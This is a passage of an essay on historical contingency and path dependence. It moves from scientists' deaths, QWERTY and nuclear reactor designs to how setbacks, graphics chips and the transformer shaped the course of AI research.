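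After a scientist died, their former co-authors published about 21 per cent fewer articles in the subfield than expected, and everyone else published about 9 per cent more. Co-authors had written only about 11 of every 100 articles, so for every 100, the subfield lost two or three from co-authors and gained seven or eight from others. The overall increase of about 5 per cent is too uncertain to rely on, but the change in who did the work is clear. It showed no sign of fading in later years, and research grants shifted in the same way.

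The newcomers came mostly from other fields rather than from the dead scientist's rivals within the subfield. They drew on different earlier research, and their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. According to a summary of the research by Azoulay and colleagues, these outsiders often used ideas from elsewhere to work on the subfield's mainstream questions. The questions therefore stayed much the same, although the people and methods changed.

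Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the leading scientists, not because those scientists used control of grants or journals to keep them out. After a leading scientist died, fewer outsiders entered fields where the scientist's co-authors were a close-knit group or had influence over funding and publication. A small group can therefore preserve a field's direction after its leader dies.

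These results are good evidence that individuals affect the direction of research for some years, but weaker evidence that they change it permanently. A scientist who died at 61 might have retired at 70, and the same outsiders might have arrived then with the same ideas. In that case, the death brought the change forward by nine years.

### Keyboards and reactor designs

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed case of a bad design surviving by accident. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traced it to American typewriters of the 1870s, whose neighbouring metal arms jammed if a typist used them in quick succession. Typists learned the layout because offices used it, and their training gave offices a reason to keep buying it. August Dvorak, an educational psychologist, patented a rival layout in 1936. David reported that, in US Navy experiments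 in the 1940s, retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They thought the Navy's experiments were badly designed, and noted signs that Dvorak, who stood to profit from his patent, had been involved in them. In a 1956 test for the US government, typists who retrained on his keyboard did no better than QWERTY typists who had extra practice.

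The size of the Dvorak layout's advantage over QWERTY matters more than whether it has one. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours. If Dvorak makes a typist 40 per cent more productive, the typist recovers the lost time after 100/0.4 = 250 hours of typing. If the advantage is 5 per cent, it takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. With an advantage that small, staying with QWERTY is reasonable for someone who types only part of the day. Anyone can now change the layout in a computer's settings, but very few people do. This suggests that the advantage is small, although habit and shared computers also discourage switching.

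In a 1995 article, Liebowitz and Margolis used disputes like this one to distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- *First-degree* path dependence means that early events affected the outcome but did no harm, as with the side of the road on which a country drives.
- *Second-degree* path dependence means that the outcome turned out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when they made the choice.
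- *Third-degree* path dependence means that people could have had a better outcome at an acceptable cost, and knew enough to choose it, but ended up with the worse one anyway.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that economists had plenty of evidence for the first two degrees and very little for the third. They were probably right about QWERTY. But their classification is about waste, and an event can redirect a technology without causing waste. Frankfurt's airport seems to be a first-degree case, since the estimated differences in profit between the possible locations were small. It was still a change of direction for Berlin and for everyone who worked in either city. Similarly, a change in who controls AI could matter even if both possible owners would have run it equally well.

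Nuclear power is a better example of an early choice between designs. A reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. The main alternatives in the 1950s used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or a graphite moderator with a gas coolant.

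Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), attributed the success of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy. The Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and under Admiral Hyman Rickover it developed one cooled by pressurised water. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, Rickover's team adapted a naval design for the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. American manufacturers already had experience with light-water reactors, and gained more by selling them at low fixed prices in the 1960s. Government support helped them sell the design in Europe. In 1969 France abandoned its own gas-cooled design and switched to light water.

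The naval programme probably changed which reactor design most countries used, but it did not determine whether nuclear electricity would exist. Britain opened a gas-cooled plant at Calder Hall in 1956, a year before Shippingport. Other designs could also work, as Canada has run heavy-water reactors for decades and Britain did the same with gas-cooled ones.

Cowan doubted that light water was the best choice, but this is much harder to establish. By the time anyone could compare the designs, engineers had built far more light-water reactors and learned how to improve them. Nobody knows how good a gas-cooled reactor would be after the same amount of practice. If it would have been better, the choice of light water was most likely second-degree path dependence, because no one in the 1950s had the operating experience to tell. Britain's later decision to build a light-water reactor is some evidence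 for that design, though by then it could also draw on other countries' experience.

### Reactor accidents

American utilities had practically stopped ordering nuclear reactors by the time one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted on 28 March 1979. Their orders had reached a record in 1973, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the accident. These dates do not support the common view that the accident, which released little radiation, ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States.

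The main causes were already at work. American demand for electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year before the 1973 oil crisis and about 3 per cent a year afterwards, which lengthened its doubling time from ten years to twenty-three. Utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned. Construction costs were also rising, and high interest rates made long projects more expensive.

The accident did affect plants that were under construction. The regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, then required changes to equipment, training and emergency plans. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished building it, but the local government refused to take part in the evacuation plan the new rules required, and the plant never went into commercial service. Most of the other plants did, and the United States went from about 70 working reactors in 1979 to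 about 110 in 1990. The accident contributed to delay and extra cost for the typical plant, and decided whether a few opened at all. It may also have discouraged utilities from ordering again when conditions improved, but this effect is hard to separate from that of cheap coal and gas.

France is a rough comparison. It was building reactors very similar to the one at Three Mile Island when the accident happened, and it kept building them because it had little coal or oil of its own and a state-owned utility with a long construction programme. If the accident alone had been enough to stop nuclear power, it should have had more effect in France.

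The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was far worse than the accident at Three Mile Island and spread radioactive material across Europe. Here too, the decline had begun earlier, as the number of reactors started each year had peaked worldwide in the mid-1970s. The political effects varied by country. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987, and Italy had closed all its plants by 1990. It is hard to imagine that happening so soon without Chernobyl. Yet Austrians had voted in November 1978, before either accident, not to open a completed plant. In 1980, after Three Mile Island, Swedes voted to phase out nuclear power, but Sweden still has working reactors. A vote taken soon after an accident is therefore poor evidence of what a country will do in the long run.

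Chernobyl had a clearer effect on one reactor design. The reactor that exploded was an RBMK, a Soviet type with a graphite moderator and water cooling. Under some conditions, its power could surge as the water boiled away. Soviet engineers modified the existing RBMKs and completed two more, but Russia then built light-water reactors instead. It was already building those before the accident, so Chernobyl may only have hastened the end of the RBMK.

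This evidence is weaker than the evidence on Japanese cities. Every country with reactors knew about both accidents, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Countries also differed in fuel supplies, politics and ownership, and any of these could explain why they responded differently.

### Why some shocks last

The size of a shock is a poor guide to how long its effects will last. The bombing of Japan was far more violent than the opening of a military air terminal in Frankfurt, but its effect on the relative size of cities faded. What people built because of a shock is a better guide. The division of Germany led to an air hub in Frankfurt, the Navy's submarines led to experience with one reactor design, and OSRD's contracts led to clusters of firms and inventors. Each of these gave people a reason to continue in the same direction after the original cause had gone.

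A shock probably also has more effect when a technology is young. Japan's main cities were old, and people had strong reasons to return to them, whereas electronics in 1940 and nuclear power in 1950 were young industries. German air travel is an exception. It was already well established when its hub moved, but the country's division had closed off the old location for forty years.

Rules can also prolong a shock's effect, as they did after Three Mile Island. Unlike an airport, a rule may take little effort to remove, so whether it lasts depends on whether anyone with enough power wants to remove it. The effect of a scientist's death on a subfield also depends on what other people do, and would be smaller if close colleagues kept outsiders away.

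We cannot infer from these cases how often shocks have lasting effects. Redding and colleagues chose to study an airport hub partly because a hub is so expensive to create that, once it is built, there is little reason to move it. That made a lasting effect especially likely, yet the leading airport changed in only one of their sixteen countries, Germany. Gross and Sampat also note that governments have often tried and failed to create technology clusters.

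### How far the cases apply to AI

AI changes much faster than cities do. At an *r* of 0.9 a year, about half of a shock remains after six years, which is a short time for a city but a long time in AI. The transformer is only nine years old, and developers replace their leading models within months. An advantage that depends on one model should therefore disappear sooner than an advantage in city size. Data centres, power supplies and software written for a particular chip last longer, so the comparison with an airport suits them better. A firm considering a change of chips has to weigh the cost of rewriting its software, much as an airline considering a change of hub has to weigh the cost of a new terminal.

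Reactors resemble AI in that governments paid for much of the early work and worry about accidents. But a reactor takes years to build and runs for decades, so a poor choice of design is expensive to correct, whereas a new AI model can reach millions of users in a day. Countries could also replace nuclear power with coal and gas. Whether AI has a substitute depends on the task, so the history of reactors may lead us to overestimate how easily an accident could stop the most valuable uses of AI.

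Laboratories seem a closer comparison, since AI is itself a field of research. But Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to fields with very expensive equipment and only a few large teams, such as particle physics. Training the most capable AI models is now work of that kind. An outsider can publish a good idea but cannot test it at full scale without money for a great deal of computing. The results probably apply to the smaller groups that study AI methods on modest budgets, where a newcomer needs little more than an idea and a willingness to disagree with the field's leaders.

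Gross and Sampat are cautious about applying their findings to the present. Research is now larger and more international than in 1940, and knowledge may spread more easily. Public funding for AI in one region might therefore help companies elsewhere almost as much as local ones, which would weaken its effect on where the industry settles. The funding could still influence which methods researchers pursue, because other countries can copy a method they didn't fund.

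## Did early setbacks and graphics chips change which kind of AI was built?

In the 1960s and 1970s, most leading AI researchers worked on symbolic AI. Almost all prominent AI systems today are neural networks. Some people blame the long delay on a hostile book and a hostile government report. Others say neural networks succeeded by luck, because chips made for video games happened to suit them. Perhaps neural networks could not have achieved much until computing was cheap, and were bound to succeed once it was.

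### What Minsky and Papert proved

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. His Mark 1 machine had a grid of 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and eight output units. Each intermediate unit received signals from up to 40 sensors, according to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). An output unit multiplied each signal it received by a weight, added up the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Training adjusted only these weights.

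In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked what such a machine could not do. A simple example is the exclusive-or task, in which a unit with two inputs must fire when exactly one of them is on. Let the weights be *a* and *b* and the threshold *θ*. The unit must fire for either input alone, so *a* > *θ* and *b* > *θ*. It must stay silent when both inputs are off, so *θ* is at least zero. But then

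*a* + *b* > 2*θ* ≥ *θ*,

and the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong. Training cannot help, because no suitable weights exist.

Minsky and Papert used similar reasoning on a more interesting task, deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose that each intermediate unit sees only a small patch of the grid. Take a long figure in two pieces that a certain change at the left end would join. A change at the right end would also join them, but both changes together would leave two pieces again. Let *S* be the machine's total for the original figure, which must not exceed a threshold of zero. If the left change adds *L* and the right change adds *R*, then *S* + *L* and *S* + *R* must both be above zero. No patch covers both ends, so making both changes adds *L* + *R*. The new total is

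*S* + *L* + *R* > −*S* ≥ 0,

and the machine wrongly reports a single piece. This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

Larger patches help only to a limited extent. Determining whether the number of active sensors is odd or even requires at least one intermediate unit that takes input from the whole grid. Determining whether a figure on a 100-by-100 grid is in one piece requires some units that take input from many hundreds of points. An ordinary computer could do both tasks with a short program and little memory.

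These proofs did not cover networks with more trainable layers. One extra unit is enough to compute exclusive-or. It fires only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. With weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, one active input gives a total of 1, so the output unit fires, while two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it does not. Rosenblatt and his colleagues already knew that extra layers could do this, but nobody had a good method for training them. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to many layers would be sterile, and said it was important to find out whether they were right. Papert (1988) later complained that AI researchers had treated the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad.

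### How neural networks lost support

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and concluded that the theorems alone did not justify abandoning neural networks. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block reasonably replied to the theorems that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd number of dots, so a machine meant to imitate human perception need not do so either. In a 1996 article, Olazaran argued that the book ended the debate because symbolic AI was by then an established field, with its own leaders and control over funding. Its researchers also had the best access to digital computers, which carried out instructions one at a time and suited symbolic programs better than networks.

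This is a good explanation of how a narrow result came to discredit a whole approach, but it perhaps gives too little weight to the technical problem. Block could call networks with several layers promising but could not explain how to train them, whereas symbolic AI had working programs.

The dates also count against the idea that the book killed neural network research, because the decline had begun earlier, as it had for American nuclear reactor orders before Three Mile Island. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks in 1966, when its funding ran out. Bernard Widrow at Stanford University had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. The Navy's research office gave grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give millions. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Navy office, told Olazaran that well before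 the book appeared, Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums. Rosenblatt kept working on a perceptron that was supposed to see, hear and speak until he died in a boating accident in 1971. But many of Minsky and Papert's arguments were well known by the mid-1960s, so they may have had more influence than the date of their book suggests.

The missing training method was backpropagation. It works back from the output layer by layer, calculating how much each weight contributed to the network's error, so that each weight can be adjusted to reduce that error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in a 1986 *Nature* article. Yann LeCun and David Parker had independently developed similar methods at about the same time, and Paul Werbos had described the method in his 1974 Harvard thesis, but few people in AI noticed it. The twelve years between the thesis and the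 article roughly indicate how long the unpopularity of neural networks delayed the method.

A delay to the method did not necessarily delay what people could do with it. Large neural networks need a training method, plenty of data and cheap computing, so they become practical at

*T* = max(*T*method, *T*data, *T*computing).

If cheap computing arrives in 2010, it makes no difference to *T* whether the method arrives in 1974 or 1986.

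Computing power seems to have been the obstacle. AlexNet, the network that convinced most researchers in 2012, needed about 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations to train. In 1987 the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski estimated that simulating the brain would take 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times what the largest general-purpose computers could do. That puts those computers at about 10¹⁰. At that speed, training AlexNet once would have taken around nineteen months, and researchers usually have to train a network many times before it works well. No one in 1987 had a million labelled photographs to train it on, either.

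The formula is too strict for smaller networks. From the mid-1980s, researchers at Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 banks could buy cheque-reading machines that used them. If backpropagation had caught on in 1974, such machines might have come some years earlier. A larger group of researchers might also have found methods that needed less computing, or persuaded someone to build special chips. A commenter under *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, doubts that special chips would have helped, because silicon was expensive. A network needs many circuits working at once, whereas an ordinary processor is cheaper because it reuses a small set of circuits. On this evidence, the setback probably delayed some modest products but had much less effect on when large networks succeeded.

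The early setbacks had more effect on who did the work. The historian Thomas Haigh describes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, how neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s and came back mainly through people outside the leading AI laboratories. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Hinton had trained in both psychology and AI. Hinton left the United States for Toronto partly because he objected to computer scientists working on Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence programme, and his move helped make Canada a centre of neural network research.

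### The Lighthill report and the AI winters

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to survey AI research. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain, and work meant to connect the two, mostly by building robots. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he thought automation and brain science had made real gains but was far more dismissive of research on artificial intelligence for its own sake. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and other scientists' comments, including objections from Donald Michie, who led Britain's best-known AI group, at Edinburgh.

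Lighthill's survey was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?* that the Council had steered Lighthill beforehand. Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, and says the Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing Michie's funding. If Haigh is right, Lighthill's absence would not have saved Michie's laboratory, because the Council would still have wanted to cut its funding and could have asked someone else to write the report.

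British AI suffered after Lighthill's report. Williams (2024) calls the following years a lean time and notes that by 1979 Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academics. But in a 1982 letter that Agar found, Lighthill claimed that the reorganisation after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with Michie on the sidelines. Lighthill was not a neutral judge of his own report's effects, and the department's small size in 1979 casts doubt on his claim.

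The cuts lasted about a decade. In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year, $850 million computing project that emphasised AI, and Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which again paid for AI research. The Lighthill report seems to have interrupted British funding only temporarily, although not everyone who had left the field or the country came back.

Whether the report had any effect outside Britain is disputed. Bundy (2019), in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, blames it for drastic cuts across the world, the so-called AI winter. He joined Edinburgh in 1971 and remembers the period well, but he was where the damage was worst. Haigh looked instead at the membership of SIGART, the main American computing society's special interest group on AI. Membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by the middle of 1978. It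 grew by about 19 per cent a year before the report and about 23 per cent a year after it. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

A membership fee is much smaller than a research grant, so these figures measure interest better than funding. Haigh accepts that a few famous American laboratories may have lost funding, but he points to a different cause. Congress had become worried about military influence over universities and required military research money to serve military needs, which it would have done without Lighthill. Haigh's figures are good evidence against a general collapse of AI in the 1970s, but they don't show how much the best-funded groups lost.

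The report also did not set back neural networks in particular. Olazaran notes that Lighthill gave research resembling neural networks, which he discussed under brain studies, as much attention as symbolic AI, and that the British cuts fell mainly on robotics.

The setback to symbolic AI did more for neural networks. In the 1980s, companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. In another column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh dates the real AI winter to the end of that boom. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its peak in 1986 until about 1999. Haigh thinks the loss of faith in rules made room for other approaches, including methods based on probability. Similarly, when a leading scientist died in medical research, outsiders moved into the subfield. Neural networks benefited from the loss of faith in rules,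 but they remained marginal until the 2010s, so it did not settle which approach would win.

### Chips made for video games

A video game redraws about a million pixels dozens of times a second and calculates the colour of each in much the same way. Companies such as Nvidia therefore made graphics chips with many simple calculators that work at the same time. A neural network can use the same arrangement. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications, and none depends on the result of another.

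At first, anyone who wanted to use a graphics chip for other work had to express the problem as an image to be drawn. Around 2001, manufacturers began to let programmers write small programs for the chips. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a neural network on one in 2004 and found that it ran about twenty times faster than on an ordinary processor. In 2006, Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft reported a speedup of about four times for a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that looks for the same small patterns all over an image.

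Nvidia made graphics chips much easier to use for general calculations in 2007 when it released CUDA, software that let people program them in a version of the common language C. Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported in 2009 that graphics chips could train some networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary dual-core processor. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Lugano, Switzerland, used the chips to set a record for reading handwritten digits in 2010. In 2011 their convolutional network won a contest to recognise traffic signs, making about half as many errors as people did.

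Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, then trained a neural network called AlexNet for five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards. They entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs learned from 1.2 million photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and it made an error only if all five were wrong. AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, while the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features, had 26.2 per cent. The previous year's winner had managed 25.8 per cent, so the older methods had stopped improving. The following year, most of the leading entrants used neural networks.

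### Was the meeting an accident?

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) notes that companies developed graphics chips for video games, independently of AI research. That fits Cournot's definition of chance as the meeting of independent series of causes, since children who bought games in 1999 were not trying to help neural networks and Hinton's group did nothing to make games popular.

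The two series of events became less independent over time. Ian Buck, who led the development of CUDA at Nvidia, also co-wrote a 2005 paper on running machine learning on graphics chips, and Nvidia wanted scientists as customers. So by 2007 it was no longer pure luck that researchers could train large networks on graphics chips, although Nvidia had not planned for neural networks to become its main business.

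Graphics chips also suited neural networks for mathematical reasons, so almost any cheap parallel chip would have worked. Such chips were likely to appear in some form, because from about 2005 manufacturers could no longer make a single processor much faster without overheating it and began to put several on each chip. Games mainly lowered the price, because millions of players shared the cost of designing the chips. Researchers, including some at Bell Labs, had earlier built special chips for neural networks but had too few customers to keep improving them.

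We can estimate how much time the lower price was worth. Sejnowski reckoned in 1987 that the cost of computing fell tenfold every five years. If graphics chips are *s* times as fast as ordinary processors for the same money, and a laboratory without them can spend *m* times as much, it has to wait

5 × log₁₀(*s*/*m*) years

for ordinary processors to catch up. With a tenfold advantage and the same budget, the wait is five years. With Chellapilla's factor of four it is three years, and with Raina's best case of 70 it is more than nine. A laboratory with ten times the budget would overcome a tenfold disadvantage immediately, if it could get all the processors to work together.

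In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 ordinary processor cores. The next year Adam Coates and colleagues at Stanford trained one of the same size on three machines with graphics chips. Without the chips, a large company could probably have demonstrated the power of neural networks at nearly the same time, but a small university team would have had to wait longer. The accidental availability of these chips may have brought that demonstration forward by only a year or two, while giving Toronto a chance to produce it before Google.

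Sejnowski's own forecast supports this. He expected the 10¹⁵ operations a second needed to simulate a brain to cost $3 million by about 2015, though he thought it would take a new technology, such as optical computing. In 2012, $3 million could buy around 6,000 graphics cards like Krizhevsky's, with a combined peak of nearly 10¹⁶ operations a second, or about 10,000 ordinary processors, with a combined peak of roughly 2 × 10¹⁵. These figures leave out the rest of the machine and make the generous assumption that every chip runs at full speed. But ordinary processors were enough for the forecast to come true, even without graphics cards developed for video games. Sejnowski made the forecast 25 years earlier, so he could not have adjusted it to fit the result.

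Other teams could have taken AlexNet's place too. The group in Lugano had a fast convolutional network a year earlier and could have trained a larger one. Speech researchers were also getting good results from neural networks on graphics chips. None of these groups needed AlexNet to show them that the method worked, so they meet the test of independence better than most substitutes. Without AlexNet, a delay of one or two years seems likely.

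The photographs were a separate piece of luck. Fei-Fei Li began the ImageNet collection in the mid-2000s, and her team paid tens of thousands of people to label images through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks that opened in 2005. Without that marketplace, the collection would have taken much longer or been much smaller. But companies with photo services also had a reason to build large collections, so this luck too probably changed the timing by a few years at most.

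AlexNet changed more than timing for the people and companies involved. Google bought the Toronto team's new company in 2013, and Sutskever left Google two years later to help found OpenAI. Nvidia gained an early lead among AI researchers, who wrote their software for its chips and then had a reason to keep buying them. If Google had shown the same result first with ordinary processors, Nvidia might still have become important because its chips were cheaper for this work, but its head start would have been smaller.

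### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea sometimes succeeds because it happens to suit the hardware and software of its day, even if a rival idea is better. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, but nobody could make its parts accurately and cheaply enough. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades, until graphics chips became easy to program.

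Olazaran had described something similar thirty years earlier. Symbolic AI had the advantage in the 1960s partly because digital computers worked one step at a time, as symbolic programs did. Rosenblatt's machines stored their weights in analogue parts and lost ground as digital electronics improved. Hardware has therefore favoured each approach at different times, which makes it harder to believe that it merely revealed which method was better.

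Hardware only partly explains the shift from symbolic AI to neural networks. In the 1980s several companies sold computers designed for Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Symbolic programs had excellent hardware for a time but still could not recognise speech or photographs reliably. If neural networks had never had suitable chips, symbolic AI would have stayed dominant for longer, but there is little sign that it would have solved the same problems.

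Hooker worries mainly that existing hardware will hold back the next idea. A new kind of chip takes years to design and costs tens of millions of dollars, so companies design chips for the methods people already use. Those methods then run faster, more researchers choose them, and companies design the next chips even more closely around them. These are the increasing returns of the urn models, except that a chip designer can add thousands of balls at once. Her example is the capsule network, Hinton's idea for recognising objects from different angles. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard at Google found that its basic operations ran poorly on existing chips and software. That may have held capsule networks back, or they may not have been very good. Nobody can tell until somebody pays to run them properly, which few people will do while other methods are improving quickly.

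Klinger and colleagues tested whether AI research had become narrower. They used a computer program to sort a large collection of AI papers into topics, then calculated how evenly researchers spread their work across them. One simple measure of concentration adds up the squares of the topics' shares. With ten equal topics it is 0.1, and if one topic takes 70 per cent and the other nine split the rest evenly, it is 0.5. They used several measures and found that diversity had stopped growing in recent years. Research involving companies was less diverse than university research and had more influence. Company researchers also specialised more in methods that need large amounts of data and computing.

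This agrees with Hooker's account, but other explanations would also fit. Researchers may have gathered around neural networks because they worked, which would make the narrowing a sensible response to evidence. The number of topics is also an imperfect measure, because researchers can apply one method to many topics or try many methods on one. Still, the findings show that fewer people were testing alternatives than the growth of the field would suggest. If a better method exists, it will probably be discovered later as a result, and it may never be adopted if companies have built too much around the old one by then.

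### Does more computing favour the same methods anyway?

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, gave the best-known argument that such accidents do not matter in the end. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had been the most effective by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and simpler methods that could use more computing overtook their programs. In 1997, for example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. Sutton identified search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing.

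Speech recognition is one of Haigh's better examples because the researchers did not start from neural networks. In the 1970s, a group at IBM gave up on encoding the rules of language and instead used a large body of text to calculate how likely each word was to follow another. According to Haigh, their 1984 system had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took a night to transcribe each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, similar software ran on home computers. Much of the group's text came by chance from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had typed up while defending itself against a government antitrust case. This probably made the work happen sooner, but the spread of digital text would have supplied another collection before long.

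IBM's speech system and the chess computer Deep Blue used very different methods, and both improved as computing got cheaper. This is fairly good evidence for a tendency in Leroi-Gourhan's sense, a solution that people reach separately because they face the same conditions. Here the solution was to rely on large amounts of computing and less on handwritten knowledge. The evidence that this solution would be a neural network is much weaker, because neither Deep Blue's search nor the speech system's word statistics was one.

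The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that people's knowledge had only moved into the design of the network. A convolutional network looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image because its designers knew that a cat in the corner is still a cat. AlexNet therefore depended on both computing and human insight. Sutton could reply that this insight is very general, and that it helped because it let the network learn the rest. But his lesson is hard to test if built-in knowledge counts as general when it keeps working and as the mistake he warned against when it stops.

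Sutton and Hooker also disagree less than they seem to. A method has to make good use of the computing that exists. If cheap computing had continued to mean one very fast processor, methods that work through a problem step by step might have gained the most from it. We can use Sutton's argument to predict which methods will win only after we know what kind of computing will be cheap, and Hooker argues that this may depend on something as unrelated to AI as video games.

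### The transformer and its rivals

The transformer is a more recent test of both arguments. Before it appeared in June 2017, the leading language systems were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a passage one word at a time and keep a running summary of it, so a passage of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps. The transformer can process the words in parallel during training, which makes better use of the thousands of calculators on a graphics chip. Its designers chose the parallel approach partly for this reason. If chips had developed differently, the transformer might have had a much smaller advantage.

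To see what depended on it, we need to know how much better it was than the alternatives at the same training compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. If that reduction came from hundreds of small improvements, removing any one of them would have made little difference.

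In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Adding other people's estimates for further innovations still left the total under a hundredfold. They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. When they extrapolated to much larger models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

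If "most" means more than half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, the transformer contributed a factor of at least 83, because 83 × 83 is about 6,900. Training compute for leading models has grown roughly fourfold a year, so a factor of 83 takes a little over three years. Without the transformer or any other replacement for the LSTM, language models of a given ability would have arrived at least that much later. This estimate relies on extrapolation, since nobody has trained an LSTM with as much compute as the largest models. But it suggests that AI progress may depend on a few large steps, in which case the luck of individual discoveries does not average out as it would over many small ones.

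The LSTM would probably have been replaced in less than three years. In May 2017, a month before the transformer, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a translation system that also processed words in parallel. It combined a convolutional network with attention, the mechanism the transformer is based on, which relates each word to others. Other researchers had introduced attention in 2014. Several groups were therefore trying to make better use of the same chips, and a parallel design with attention would likely have appeared within a year or two, though it might not have scaled as well as the transformer.

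The transformer's main weakness is that it compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples the comparisons. Newer rivals have tried to avoid this. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, keeps a running summary as an LSTM does, but in a form that a graphics chip can calculate in parallel. In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained Mamba and transformer models of the same size on the same data. Models with only Mamba layers did well on many tasks but were worse than the transformer at copying details from a passage, such as a number in a phone book. A hybrid in which four of 56 layers used attention beat the transformer on average across twelve standard tests.

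Research from 2025 makes the transformer's rivals look stronger still. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Maximilian Beck and colleagues trained transformers and a redesigned LSTM with between 80 million and 7 billion connection weights. At equal training compute, the new LSTM predicted text slightly better, and its advantage grew with longer passages. Beck's group had developed the design, so an independent repetition would be more convincing. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in its Kimi Linear model with layers that need less computing. It estimated that full attention would take about 1.16 times as much computing to reach the same result. If the computing used for AI grows fourfold a year, that difference equals about six weeks of growth.

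If these results hold for the largest models, a developer who had to give up the standard transformer today would lose little time. The transformer may still have made a big difference in 2017, because the new rivals use its training methods and often some of its layers, and their designers knew from its success that very large language models were worth building.

The results also suggest that the choice of design could remain open, at least for now, since a company can change it with each new model. But the software around the model is harder to change. In early 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax built a large model that mostly used a form of attention that needs less computation, then returned to full attention for its next main model that October. Its engineers said that the lighter form had done worse on problems with several steps of reasoning and that the software for running it was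 less mature.

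## Did the releases of ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1 redirect AI?

ChatGPT contained little new technology. OpenAI made it by further training a GPT-3.5 model that had finished its original training in early 2022. Liam Fedus, who worked on the project, explained in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that it used the same language model as InstructGPT, released in January 2022, and a similar training method with some conversations added. Software developers could already pay to use these models in their own products. The main new feature was a free web page where anyone could type a question.

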